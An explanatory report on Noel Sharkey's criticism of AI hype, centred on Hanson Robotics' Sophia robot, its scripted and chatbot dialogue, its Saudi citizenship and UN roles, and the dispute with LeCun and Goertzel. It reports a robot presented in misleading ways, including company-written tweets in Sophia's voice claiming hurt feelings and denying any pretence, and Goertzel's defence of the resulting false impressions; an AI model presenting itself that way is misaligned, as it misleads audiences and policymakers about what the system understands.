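# Noel Sharkey's criticism of AI hype and the Sophia robot

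## Who Noel Sharkey is, and what the Sophia robot was

Noel Sharkey is a British emeritus professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Since the 2000s, Sharkey has argued that engineers, companies and journalists mislead the public and policymakers by presenting robots and AI programs as more intelligent than they are. In 2018, Sharkey made this criticism of Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face. Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company of sculptor and roboticist David Hanson, built Sophia. By the time of Sharkey's criticism, the robot had received Saudi citizenship and a United Nations title and had appeared repeatedly on television.

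Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things, as when a driver calls a car stubborn. A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, expression or gesture. Hanson defines "social" more strictly in UN News' *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017), as designed to form relationships. A show robot is one that people build or use mainly to perform before an audience. Sophia was a social robot that was used as a show robot for most of its famous years.

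Sharkey and Sophia's makers disagree about when a machine's performance misleads. Both sides accept that people wrote much of what the robot said, but they differ over how audiences understood it and whose job it was to correct them.

### Sharkey's career

Noel Sharkey, a critic of exaggerated claims about machine intelligence, spent decades building machines that learn. Sharkey came to robotics from experimental psychology, in which they hold a doctorate. The CYBERSEC Forum, a security conference, introduced them as a speaker known for early work on neural computing (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) and genetic algorithms (programs that breed better solutions from random variants). After posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex and Exeter, they took a chair at Sheffield in 1994. According to their biography from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Sharkey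 also edited the research journal *Connection Science* for 22 years and studied the history of automata from ancient times onward.

Sharkey is also a performer. He was chief judge of every series of *Robot Wars*, the BBC contest in which amateur teams drive home-made machines into one another, and ICRAC counts about 300 television appearances in all. His public work also included museum exhibitions and robot competitions for young people from 26 countries, and he belongs to Equity, the British actors' union. A leading critic of robot spectacle therefore did a good deal to make it popular. There is some tension in that, but less than it may seem, because the *Robot Wars* teams stood by the arena holding radio controllers, and viewers had little reason to think the machines had plans of their own.

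Since 2006, Sharkey's work has centred on ethics, law and human rights in areas from policing and warfare to the care of children and old people, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Noel Sharkey*. He co-founded ICRAC, which seeks an international treaty against weapons that select and kill people without human control, and is co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Sophia was soon addressing diplomats, and campaigners for a weapons treaty need diplomats to have a fair idea of what machines can do.

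### Behind the face

Thomas Riccio's *Sophia Robot* (2021), an article in the performance-studies journal TDR, gives the fullest account of how the robot worked. Riccio is a theatre director who taught Hanson when Hanson was a doctoral student, began writing characters for Hanson's robots in 2005, and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019. His closeness to the project makes the article's praise a little less credible and its admissions rather more credible.

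Hanson Robotics first activated Sophia in Hong Kong on 14 February 2016, which RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Sophia the Robot*, gives as the robot's birthday. The public debut followed in March at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. The main engineering achievement was the face. Hanson told Jewell (2018), writing for the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization, that the skin and the machinery of expression had taken about eight years to develop. The skin is Frubber, a patented light polymer so soft that small motors can pull it into a smile with little power. Riccio counts more than thirty motors, many of them wired to the inside of the face, and DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* (2017) gives a reported total of 62 expressions. The transparent skull, which became the robot's trademark, has holes to let out heat, and the robot could overheat and shut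 down if it wore a wig.

Software used cameras in the robot's eyes and chest to detect a face, follow it, and compare it with a store of known faces, about thirty as of 2019. While the comparison ran, a programmed routine widened the robot's eyes and tilted its head. If the software found a match, the robot greeted the person by name. To the visitor, this must have looked as if the robot was coming to recognize them. Riccio explains that pauses spoil the effect, so the robot's head, face and hands keep moving during them, "creating and maintaining an illusion of thinking and feeling".

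Before the Covid-19 pandemic, four or five copies of Sophia toured at the same time. Each cost $200,000 to $250,000 to build, and an appearance earned the company $30,000 to $50,000.

### How the robot spoke

Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, explained in 2018 that the team had used three control systems to operate Sophia. The systems differ greatly in how much work a person had done beforehand.

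In the simplest mode, the robot recited a finished text that staff had loaded into a "timeline editor". Goertzel told Quartz in 2017 that machine learning could then fit facial expressions and pauses to the words. People wrote all of the robot's lines, and often the human partner's lines as well. For a commencement speech at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio rehearsed the robot with the school's president. In the script, the robot asks when it can start as a student, and the president answers that there is an application process. A company writer worked with the sponsors of a banking seminar in November 2017 on another script, which opens with an instruction for the robot to wake up and later includes cues for it to look sad and angry. The company reused scripts like this for other clients, changing the names and the sales pitch.

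The second system was a chatbot. It worked through a decision tree, a branching set of choices leading from what a person has said to one of a stock of replies. Riccio calls it a narrative tree: greetings form a branch, and each possible answer to "how are you?" is a leaf. From Riccio's description, a single exchange went roughly like this:

1. The robot records the speaker and sends the audio over the internet to Google's servers, which return it as a line of lower-case text without punctuation.
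2. The dialogue program searches that text for keywords which writers have tied to particular replies.
3. The program picks the reply that best fits the context, with some allowance for variety so that the robot does not keep repeating itself.
4. The robot speaks the reply, while tags that the writer has placed in the text set off a nod, a frown or a raised eyebrow.

Much could go wrong at the first step. Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's original character writers, told Riccio that the system could not handle a sentence with three or four clauses, and that even British speakers sometimes put on American accents to get better answers. When the program could not interpret a question, it gave a default line. The writers had also given the robot an excuse for its mistakes by presenting the character as "still learning" and only a few years old. Riccio found that audiences liked the robot more because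 of its mistakes.

In this mode, people had prepared the replies (or templates for them), the keywords and the gestures, and the software chose which line to use and when. Goertzel adds that it sometimes took a reply from an online source or generated one by a random process. Goertzel told Quartz that the closest comparison was Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and said of the robot that "she doesn't understand everything she's saying". Two people can disagree about whether a chatbot interview was scripted and both be right, because somebody has usually written each line but nobody knows which one will come next.

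The third system, OpenCog, was for research. It is a software framework whose designers hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Quartz reported that in its research configuration Sophia had no stored witty lines but could answer simple questions about its surroundings, such as whether a door was open. At a 2016 conference on AGI, the team ran the robot's dialogue largely on statistical models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick, so the machine produced the sentences using a program and training text that people had supplied. By 2018 OpenCog was controlling Sophia in a study of the robot as a meditation guide. Goertzel called this "not a highly sophisticated use" of OpenCog and said the framework was still mostly in the research phase.

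The sources disagree about which of these systems audiences saw. Hanson Robotics says on its website that Sophia holds autonomous conversations most of the time, and that for prepared speeches the robot combines a script with "AI moderated by a robot technician". Riccio reports that 90 per cent of events were scripted at first, and that a mixture of script and chatbot was introduced as the software improved. Goertzel wrote that most public appearances had used one of those two systems. The company's page carries a 2023 copyright line and may describe later software. For the years that made Sophia famous, I would trust the two insiders, neither of whom had any reason to understate the robot's abilities.

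Some sessions were open-ended. At a consciousness conference in Tucson in April 2018, the robot completed a meditation session with the author Deepak Chopra using only its chatbot mode, and the company's staff told the reporter who wrote Tucson Weekly's *Interview with a Robot* (2018) to ask anything. Both Goertzel and Hanson preferred to work this way, according to Goertzel.

### Television, the United Nations and a Saudi citizenship

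The robot became famous through American television. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in October 2016. On CNBC, Hanson asked the robot whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said it did. The clip drew millions of views. Riccio credits that line to Audrey Brown and says it got attention, as Brown intended. In April 2017, the robot appeared on *The Tonight Show* and beat the host, Jimmy Fallon, at rock-paper-scissors. When Fallon asked whether it was "basically alive", Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Quartz thought the chatbot system was probably running that night.

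On 11 October 2017, Hanson Robotics brought Sophia to a United Nations meeting in New York on technology and development, where it spoke briefly with the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed. UN News then asked the robot about its next five years and printed the answer that it would come to predict "potential futures, even when millions of factors are involved". UN News gave no indication of who, if anyone, had written the answer. The following March, the robot addressed senior NATO officers on the uses of AI, in words written by one of the company's freelance writers.

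The best-known episode took place in Riyadh on 25 October 2017, when Sophia's Saudi citizenship was announced at an investment conference hosted by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Commentators have disagreed ever since about whether the citizenship had any legal force. The press release, Business Wire's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), states that the kingdom "made the advanced lifelike humanoid robot a citizen". It quotes the panel's moderator, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, telling the robot the news on stage, and the robot thanking the kingdom. It cites no law or decree, lists no rights or duties, and mentions no citizenship papers. It then discusses NEOM, the $500 billion development zone that the Saudis had announced the day before, where robots were to be "a big feature".

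Newspapers more or less accepted the declaration. *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to Hong Kong robot Sophia*, a Washington Post report carried by the South China Morning Post, said the kingdom had "officially" granted citizenship. Popular accounts have since credited Sophia with legal personhood, but scholars mostly have not. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) calls the citizenship "honorary", and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, calls it a publicity stunt. Quartz quotes Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, as saying "It's obviously bullshit". Bryson described the idea as having "a supposed equal you can turn on and off". Riccio, who had every reason to promote the honour, writes that the Saudis never defined it and that it has no legal status.

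In November 2017 Hanson Robotics told Quartz that it was still waiting for formal documents and for a discussion of what citizenship would mean for a robot. The company also said that "Sophia" meant the whole concept, so an identical second robot would have no separate identity. It is hard to see how a nationality law could apply to a concept. Unless a decree turns up, the citizenship looks like just a title given on stage.

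Hanson Robotics says that the award came as a surprise, but the robot had an acceptance speech ready about how historic it was to be the first robot with citizenship. A machine of this kind would hardly have produced those sentences unless someone had supplied them, so someone on the robot's side probably knew before Sorkin spoke, if only by minutes. The award angered people because the robot, on stage without a headscarf, seemed to enjoy freedoms that Saudi women lacked. Women on the writing team wanted the company to give up the citizenship, but the company kept it, and the team instead wrote new chatbot replies on inequality and human rights. Hanson Robotics' page *Sophia* describes the robot as "the world's first robot citizen".

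In November 2017 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) named Sophia its first Innovation Champion at a business forum in Singapore. Haoliang Xu, UNDP's regional director for Asia and the Pacific, said in Eco-Business' *What does a lipstick-wearing robot mean for the SDGs?* that the robot embodied the spirit of innovation UNDP wanted, which meant taking risks and being willing to fail. Four months later UNDP had the robot give the keynote at a conference in Nepal. The programme, UNDP's *Conference on Technology for Public Services and Development* (2018), described "Ms. Sophia" as using voice and face recognition "combined with artificial intelligence to carry on conversations with humans". This was accurate but left out the people who wrote lines for Sophia. The intended audience included mayors and other officials from Nepal's central and local governments, who were there to learn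 what technology could do for public services.

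## Sharkey's theory: AI as illusion, and the part the press plays

Eleven years before UNDP put Sophia on a stage in Nepal, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, also a Sheffield computer scientist, published a general account of how such performances work. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Magic*, is in the 2006 volume of *Artificial Intelligence Review* and appeared online in 2007. Natural magic is the old craft of producing wonders by hidden mechanical means. The Sharkeys argue that AI and robotics continue this craft, because much of what people take for intelligence in a machine is an effect that the builder sets up and the spectator completes.

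### Natural magic with nobody inside

The Sharkeys trace the craft back to ancient temples, where priests worked statues that seemed to move or speak. Hero of Alexandria, an engineer of the first century AD, left designs for such effects. In one of them, worshippers see a priest light a fire on an altar, and then the temple doors swing open. The fire heats the air in a sealed vessel, the expanding air pushes water into a bucket, and the bucket sinks and pulls on ropes wound round the door spindles.

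In Paris in the 1730s, Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that flapped its wings, ate grain and appeared to excrete it. The wings were fine engineering, but the digestion was faked. The grain stayed in one container, and the droppings came from another that Vaucanson had filled beforehand. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk of 1770 was a bolder fraud. A turbaned figure sat at a cabinet full of clockwork, with a strong human player hidden inside.

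A sceptic could settle the question of the Turk by finding the chess player hidden inside it. A modern robot contains motors, circuits and a program, with no hidden person to find, because people supply its cleverness in advance. The illusion therefore depends far more on how spectators interpret what they see. Sophia's writers, for example, need not be present when the robot performs.

The comparison has limits, because a modern chess program really does win its games, with no player hidden in a cabinet. Any illusion lies in what people infer from the win, for instance that the program wanted to win or knew it was playing. So the theory can explain why people credit machines with minds, but it is a poor guide to how well a machine does its job.

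### What the audience brings

The Sharkeys use the term "zoomorphism" for attributing animal or human life to things that are not alive. They prefer it to "anthropomorphism" because people do this even when a machine has no human features, as long as it moves a bit like an animal. In one of their examples, *Robot Wars* audiences became distressed over Matilda, one of the programme's resident robots. This is an anecdote from the show's chief judge rather than a measured result. Still, the audience knew that Matilda was a radio-controlled machine, so their distress cannot have depended on a false belief about it.

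Sharkey (2012) adds cases from the military in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. Soldiers took their bomb-disposal robots fishing and put a rod in the gripper, and some were prepared to risk their lives to save a robot. In the mid-1990s the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel watching the test stopped it because it seemed inhumane.

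The Sharkeys also borrow the poet Coleridge's phrase "the willing suspension of disbelief" to describe how an audience agrees to treat a fiction as real while it lasts. The phrase makes robot shows sound rather innocent, because people who suspend their disbelief at a puppet theatre know what the puppets are and can stop whenever they like.

The psychologists Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the stronger claim in the 1990s that people automatically respond socially to computers, whatever they know about them. In the experiment behind the claim, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the machine they had just used, and another ten rated it on an identical machine in the next room. The first group gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, much as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks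 them in person.

The Sharkeys relied on this finding, and it has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar concedes that some participants may have assumed the two machines shared data and been polite to both, but prefers the explanation that the effect belongs to new technology and fades as people get used to it. *One size fits all?* likewise found that people did not extend small courtesies to robots as they do to other people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still expects the social response to apply to chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues. An effect first shown with twenty students was always weak support for a claim about everyone. If the effect depends on novelty, zoomorphism is less of a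 fixed human weakness than the Sharkeys supposed, and each new kind of machine may prompt it for a few years.

Their third piece of evidence comes from Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University who built an android in the likeness of a television newsreader. Ishiguro drew back a curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth behind it, without telling them the android was sitting there. By the Sharkeys' figures, 80 per cent of people spotted the android when it was still, but 76.9 per cent took it for a human when it made the small movements that people make without thinking. Scientific American's *Android Science* also reports that movement made the android harder to spot, but gives slightly different numbers: 70 per cent noticed the still android and 30 per cent the moving one.

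They also concern a two-second glimpse by people who were looking for something else. The Sharkeys report that the effect had gone after five minutes. Ishiguro told Scientific American that people could be confused for ten seconds, but not for a whole day.

### Televox, the mechanical man

Many people have long believed in thinking robots. A few minutes with an android may be enough to dispel the illusion, but most of these people have never spent that long with one. They know robots from films and newspapers, where they pick up what the Sharkeys call the cultural myth of the robot, the idea that thinking robots already exist or soon will. The Sharkeys' account of Televox, a 1927 American device, shows how such a myth can grow around a real machine.

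Roy Wensley, an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, designed Televox so that power company staff could work the switches in a distant substation by telephone. It was a bank of relays (electrically operated switches) with tuned circuits that each responded to a single pitch. *1927 – Televox – Roy J. Wensley*, on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo, reprints a description from the time of how an owner might phone home to control appliances. The ringing telephone trips a relay that lifts the receiver and starts a buzzer. The caller blows a high note on a pitch pipe, twice for the oven or three times for the furnace, and Televox returns the same number of buzzes to confirm the connection. Another buzz, long or short, indicates whether the switch is open or closed. A lower note on a second pipe flips the switch, and the lowest note, on a third pipe, makes Televox hang up.

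Wensley rigged a laboratory door to open at the words "Open sesame", but speech was too complicated for everyday use. Three of the machines were already working at reservoirs in Washington, where they reported the water level to anyone who telephoned and did the job of watchmen.

Westinghouse demonstrated the device in New York on 13 October 1927. The next day, the *New York Times* called it a mechanical "man" that obeyed the human voice in a front-page story, although a lower line of the headline described it as sensitive to a "certain tone". On 23 October the paper printed a cartoon of the boxes with jointed limbs. By the end of December the story had reached New Zealand, where the Manawatu Herald's *A Mechanical "Man"* (1927) predicted that housewives would run the home and order meals by Televox, then arrive for dinner at the same time as their husbands.

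In February 1928 Wensley gave the machine a body by mounting a portable control unit in a wallboard figure with a head, arms and legs. He had it unveil a portrait of George Washington for Washington's birthday. Three weeks later, the Otago Witness's *Recently-Developed "Artificial Man"* (1928) credited it with an "electrical brain" and the ability to do almost any household task. Wensley later added a voice, recorded on a loop of film. Photographs show the figure smoking a cigar.

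In the Sharkeys' account, Westinghouse's publicists called the device a mechanical man, reporters credited it with more abilities, cartoonists drew it with limbs, and the engineer built a body to match the cartoons. The body then gave the next reporter something better to photograph. Nobody had to lie outright, because each party added only a little to what others had already claimed and could fairly say that the idea had come from elsewhere.

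Historians disagree about who pushed for dressing up the machine. Allison Marsh, in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*, writes that Westinghouse's advertising department refused to help, so Wensley paid for a demonstration model from a discretionary budget and dressed it up on a salesman's instinct. According to Black Gate's *Telelux and Rastus*, the public relations staff prodded him into it. Both accounts may be right about different months. The dates support the point that matters most to the Sharkeys' argument, since the limbs appeared in a newspaper four months before they appeared on the machine.

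Marsh also portrays Wensley as more divided than the loop suggests. Wensley went to great trouble to correct reporters who claimed that Televox could manage an entire home, but its wallboard figure of a man still gave that impression. Press coverage also weakened his corrections. In January 1929 the Hawera Star's *Mechanical Man* (1929) quoted Wensley in a sober explanation of how telephone lines make remote control cheaper, but its headline still described the device as a man.

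Westinghouse had refined the technique by the New York World's Fair of 1939, where it showed Elektro, an aluminium humanoid over two metres tall. An operator gave the robot spoken orders, and it seemed to understand them. According to Marsh, the equipment registered only the rhythm of the syllables. "Will you come / down / front please" set the robot moving, but so would other words grouped three, one and two with the same pauses. Its replies came from gramophone records. Nobody was hidden inside, and the audience could hear every word of the command, which must have made the trick more convincing.

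It is harder to find anyone who made a bad decision because of the Televox publicity. The US military looked into using the device to fire guns from a distance, and small airports considered it for switching on runway lights, both of which a remote-controlled switch could do.

### The rule of honesty

Researchers can fall for the illusion too, often because of the words they use. Sharkey takes this point from Drew McDermott, a Yale professor of AI, who complained that programmers gave their routines names such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics", because they describe what the programmer hopes for, and warned that they may mislead the programmer most of all. He suggested renaming the routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

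The Sharkeys accept illusion as a legitimate aim for roboticists, provided that researchers say openly that they are creating one and describe the results they have now, not the ones they hope to have. Under this rule, Wensley was free to build a wallboard man, but the 1928 advertisement that presented Televox as the coming "servant of the future" broke the second condition. It is hard to tell from the rule's wording who must be told about the illusion, for example whether it is enough for a builder to explain it in a technical journal but not to a theatre audience.

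The Sharkeys worry about dishonesty because policymakers who mistake the illusion for the real thing may let machines make decisions in war, policing and the care of vulnerable people. Their later work judges deception by the harm it does. Noel Sharkey argued most strongly about the military uses. He told reporters in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the armed forces "have a strange view of AI based on science fiction", and that the danger lay in giving "dumb" machines the power to kill.

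The fullest example is software that Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed to keep armed robots within the laws of war. It includes a variable for guilt, V_guilt. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, Sharkey and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, describe V_guilt as a single number that goes up each time the system registers an ethical violation, which people have to report (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013). Once V_guilt exceeds a fixed maximum, the program sets another value to zero and the robot stops firing, much as a thermostat cuts off the heating. Sharkey and Suchman point out that "weapons disabler" would describe the mechanism just as well, without suggesting to a minister or a general that the robot feels remorse.

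Arkin could reply that a weapon which disables itself after a violation is worth having, whatever it is called. In the interview *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, Sharkey (2010) grants that Arkin means well and that the misconduct of human soldiers, which prompted the work, is real. Their disagreement there is largely about perception, because rules of conduct are useless to a robot that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant. The two men bet a pint of beer on whether the technology for this would be in use within twenty-five years. Arkin expected that it would, and Sharkey thought that too optimistic.

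The examples in Sharkey's 2012 article do not establish how far this language influences policy. Sharkey quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said that robots do not get hungry or afraid and do not forget their orders, and replies that the same is true of a landmine and a washing machine. The reply is a good one, and the quotation shows that a senior official talked loosely. But none of the examples shows that officials bought or deployed a weapon because they believed such a description.

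### "A dangerous dream"

Researchers can follow the rule of honesty without taking a view on whether machines will ever think, but Sharkey gave one in a 2009 *New Scientist* interview headed "Why AI is a dangerous dream". Sharkey dismissed Ray Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's predictions of superhuman machines as a fairy tale, and questioned their assumption that intelligence is a kind of computation. Sharkey said it might be, but the mind could equally be a physical system that no computer can reproduce. The danger Sharkey saw was that people would trust machines with no possibility of empathy or understanding.

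Some readers thought this doubt was unsupported. If the mind is physical, they asked, what about its physics could a computer not copy? Sharkey did not say. One reader compared the interview to the arguments of 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, which moved from "nobody has done it" to "there must be a reason nobody can". Others tried to supply the missing argument. They suggested that the brain may depend on continuous processes that digital steps can only approximate, or that philosophers may not have settled what it takes for a physical object to carry out a given computation. Both points raise real questions, but neither shows that a machine cannot think.

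The readers were right that Sharkey gave no argument, though they sometimes answered a stronger claim than the one he made. Sharkey could fairly say that the mind "might not be" computational, since he did not know whether it was. But he also claimed that computers have no possibility of understanding, which he could not know without knowing whether minds are computational.

Agnosticism about machine consciousness, which is a separate matter from intelligence, still has able defenders. In a study reported by the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Tom McClelland finds no evidence that the right computation would produce consciousness, and none that consciousness has to be biological. On intelligence, Sharkey predicted in the 2010 interview that there would be "a lot of very clever applications" but no "great leaps in AI". The prediction of no great leaps now looks wrong.

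Sharkey objected to autonomous weapons because machines at the time could not tell a wounded soldier from a dangerous one. That objection would stand even if all human thought were computation, and it did not require Sharkey's sceptical forecast about AI to hold for ever. Sharkey conceded in a 2012 footnote that a "black swan event" might one day change their scepticism, but said nobody should rely on one when civilians' lives were at stake.

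## The dispute about Sophia in 2017 and 2018

Noel Sharkey's essay on Sophia appeared in Forbes in November 2018, after more than a year of argument about the robot. The essay's text was not available for this report. In a blog post from the same month, *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically*, Bryson (2018) describes it as a long article documenting the history of show robots.

Sharkey's case against Sophia is therefore inferred here from the Sharkeys' earlier papers. Their rule of honesty allowed Hanson Robotics to build a robot that seemed to think, as long as the company told people that it only seemed to. The keynote in Nepal broke that rule because UNDP's programme did not mention the people who wrote Sophia's lines. A mayor considering a chatbot for the town hall could not tell whether Sophia was reciting a script or holding a conversation. This criticism would hold even if nobody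 had lied and Sophia's software had been excellent.

### Conjuring and real magic

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, was much ruder. In January 2018 he linked to a Business Insider interview with Sophia from the month before and wrote that the robot "is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and told Business Insider that it was "complicit in this scam". Business Insider reported his attack in Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*.

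Not all of LeCun's names fit. "Wizard of Oz" doesn't, because the Wizard was a man working levers behind a curtain and Sophia's chatbot picked its replies without an operator. "Potemkin", after the painted villages that supposedly fooled a Russian empress, is closer, though Sophia did have some machinery behind the front. LeCun's comparison with conjuring is nearly the same as the Sharkeys', but he was contrasting Sophia with real AI, while they had argued that much of AI and robotics involved illusion.

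A reply posted on the robot's Twitter account on 7 January said that it was "a bit hurt" and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* reprints the tweet. James Vincent pointed out in The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* that a person had written it. LeCun answered on Facebook that the robot had no feelings or opinions and that many people "are being deceived" into thinking it intelligent.

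His evidence was a reply from a fan, who told Sophia not to take the criticism personally and ended with "I love you, Sophia". This is weak, because the fan may have been playing along, as people do when they write to soap opera characters. Another exchange under the same tweet is stronger evidence. One user asked whether the robot or somebody at Hanson Robotics wrote the tweets. When a second user asked if the first was serious, the first replied that they had no idea. The robot had talked about Elon Musk's tweets in an interview, so they saw no reason it shouldn't write its own. This is only one unsure person, but the reasoning was sensible given what the company had shown the public. It also follows the pattern of Televox, where each performance made the next claim easier to believe.

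The tweet is hard to defend. A scientist had made a factual criticism, and Hanson Robotics could have replied under its own name. Instead, somebody asserted in the robot's voice that the robot was learning from experience and was not pretending. This was different from having the robot ask to enrol at an art school, which is recognisable as comedy.

Vincent had been criticising the company since the Saudi announcement. In The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017), he wrote that David Hanson was "in the theater business" and exploited misconceptions about AI to sell the illusion. He cited Hanson's years at Disney, where Hanson had been lead sculptor of the Heffalump balloons for a Winnie-the-Pooh ride. A career in theme parks is evidence of skill, but little evidence of whether he misled anyone. The article also quotes the British television host Piers Morgan,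 who remarked while interviewing the robot, "Obviously these are programmed answers." This counts in the company's favour, because it means some of the robot's audience heard the truth while they were watching.

Vincent's better argument was that people needed an accurate idea of what AI could do, because courts were already using biased algorithms in sentencing and governments were using AI for surveillance. Vincent thought Sophia was making the public's idea of AI less accurate. Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) made much the same complaint in *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, arguing that giving AI a human platform leaves people with a false sense of what the technology is. Their criticism came from inside the industry, since Kriti Sharma ran AI at the accounting-software company Sage.

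In *Much Ado about Robots* (Cato Unbound, 2018), Ryan Calo, a law professor who writes about robots, advised readers to "note the ugly irony" of Sophia's citizenship "and move on". Calo had also toyed with the idea of giving machines human rights, but had come to think that the useful work was in law and policy that would steer robotics towards human flourishing.

This seems right as advice about robot citizenship, but it works less well against Sharkey's worry, because lawmakers and policymakers were in the robot's audiences. Still, LeCun, Vincent and Bryson did not name any official who made a bad decision because of Sophia. The critics had good evidence that the robot's makers presented it misleadingly, some evidence that it confused people, and no evidence that the confusion affected any policy.

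### "A work of aspirational fiction"

Hanson defended Sophia as art and as a research platform. The Hanson Robotics website, written in the robot's voice, describes Sophia as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character" and partly "real science". Hanson put the case more boldly in 2018, in remarks that Riccio quotes. He said that if the team made the robot "only about the reality of robots today", it would be unable to "deliver the truth", and that Sophia had to be "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction".

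Riccio makes the strongest case for this defence. Nobody judges a song or a play by engineering standards, and an audience does not need to know what an actor really feels. In his view, critics who measured Sophia against the most advanced AI were applying the wrong standard. This is a complete answer for some appearances, such as the 2016 festival in Hong Kong where the robot sang a Björk song to a crowd of more than 60,000. It is difficult to see what technical disclosure the company owed that audience.

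But Hanson and Riccio also described roles for the robot beyond theatre. Hanson told UN News that robots like Sophia could be useful in education, factories and search and rescue. Riccio writes that educating the public about AI was one of the robot's primary roles. Giving people a false picture of AI does more harm when the robot is meant to educate them than when it is performing in a play.

Riccio, the company's former creative director, asks whether he was complicit in a ruse and answers that it is "a matter of perception". He later says the danger of robots like Sophia is that they lull people into believing that robots think and feel on their own. LeCun made much the same criticism.

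In June 2018 Riccio wrote the robot a speech for CogX, a London conference, in reply to critics of its AI. He had the robot call itself a prototype and each public appearance an experiment, and ask whether the emotion people felt came from them or from the situation. This was more candid than most of the robot's material, but the passages Riccio prints do not mention a writer, so the robot appeared to be defending itself.

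### Goertzel's defence

Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, made narrower and clearer claims than Hanson. He told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and his other interviews support this. He had compared the robot's dialogue system to Siri, and in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) he said, "None of this is what I would call AGI".

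Goertzel did claim that Sophia was "absolutely cutting-edge" in integrating perception, action and dialogue. Vincent conceded that Sophia was not a toy, but said it was not groundbreaking in the way that work at DeepMind or the universities was. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, told Quartz that combining so many humanlike components was probably the robot's biggest contribution, although others had done each part better. Disney's mechanical Abraham Lincoln, for example, had a less jarring face. The integration was real work, but the claim that it was cutting-edge rests mostly on Goertzel's word, since he did not compare Sophia with rival robots.

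Goertzel also accused LeCun of a double standard, because Facebook and Hanson Robotics were both building narrow AI, meaning programs for particular tasks, and LeCun called only his own kind real. The accusation has some merit. But LeCun's complaint was that people believed the robot understood them, and Sophia's Twitter account, unlike Facebook's software, had said that the robot's feelings were hurt. The accusation also doesn't apply to the Sharkeys, who had criticized the whole field. Goertzel's other charges, that Facebook had used machine learning to spread Russian propaganda and that the critics were jealous, are irrelevant to whether Sophia misled anybody.

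His much better reply was that "even if you tell them she doesn't understand ..." The *Robot Wars* fans who were upset about Matilda knew it was radio-controlled. Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed Sophia for National Geographic, said he knew the robot was not human but still felt "kind of a connection".

Goertzel later had a stronger version of the experience. In Metz (2022), *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*, he recalls performing in a band with Desdemona, another robot he had built, and believing for a few minutes that it was sentient. When he stopped playing and thought about it, he realised that this was nonsense.

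But if Goertzel is right that audiences enjoy Sophia just as much after learning that it understands nothing, the company has lost its main excuse for not telling them.

Goertzel's most revealing argument was about AGI. He told Vincent it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia had reached it, but he saw advantages in the mistake:

- For most of his career, people had thought human-level AI was hopeless. Now, he said, half the public believed it already existed.
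- He expected it within five to ten years, so people who thought it had arrived were making a smaller error than people who thought it never would.
- Nobody outside the field could follow an explanation of how his logic engine prunes its inference trees, but a "beautiful smiling robot face" gave people the feeling that AGI might be "nearby and viable".

He also mentioned that massive publicity is useful to a startup, which nobody would dispute.

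In interviews, Goertzel followed the Sharkeys' rule and described the results he had. But by his own account, the robot's face gave audiences the impression that he had already achieved the results he hoped for. Most of Sophia's dialogue came from a decision tree, so neither the dialogue nor the robot's appeal to viewers in 2017 was evidence of how close AGI was.

Goertzel's ten-year forecast runs to late 2027, and Vincent's dismissal of questions about superintelligence as "indulgent sideshows" is harder to defend now. Even if the forecast proves correct, that would not help Goertzel's argument much, because he was defending a method of persuasion that would have worked equally well for a false forecast.

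His comparison of the two errors is also too quick. He measures them in years. Measured by what people might do, the order could easily reverse: someone who thinks a machine already understands may hand it a decision today. (Someone who thinks machines never will may fail to prepare, which is a serious cost too, and Goertzel is entitled to press it.)

Hanson said on *The Tonight Show* that Sophia was "basically alive", a claim Vincent called "grossly misleading". Asked about it, Goertzel said that Hanson was an artist speaking from the heart, a sculptor who wanted his sculptures to come alive. Hanson may well have meant it that way, but the show's viewers did not get that explanation.

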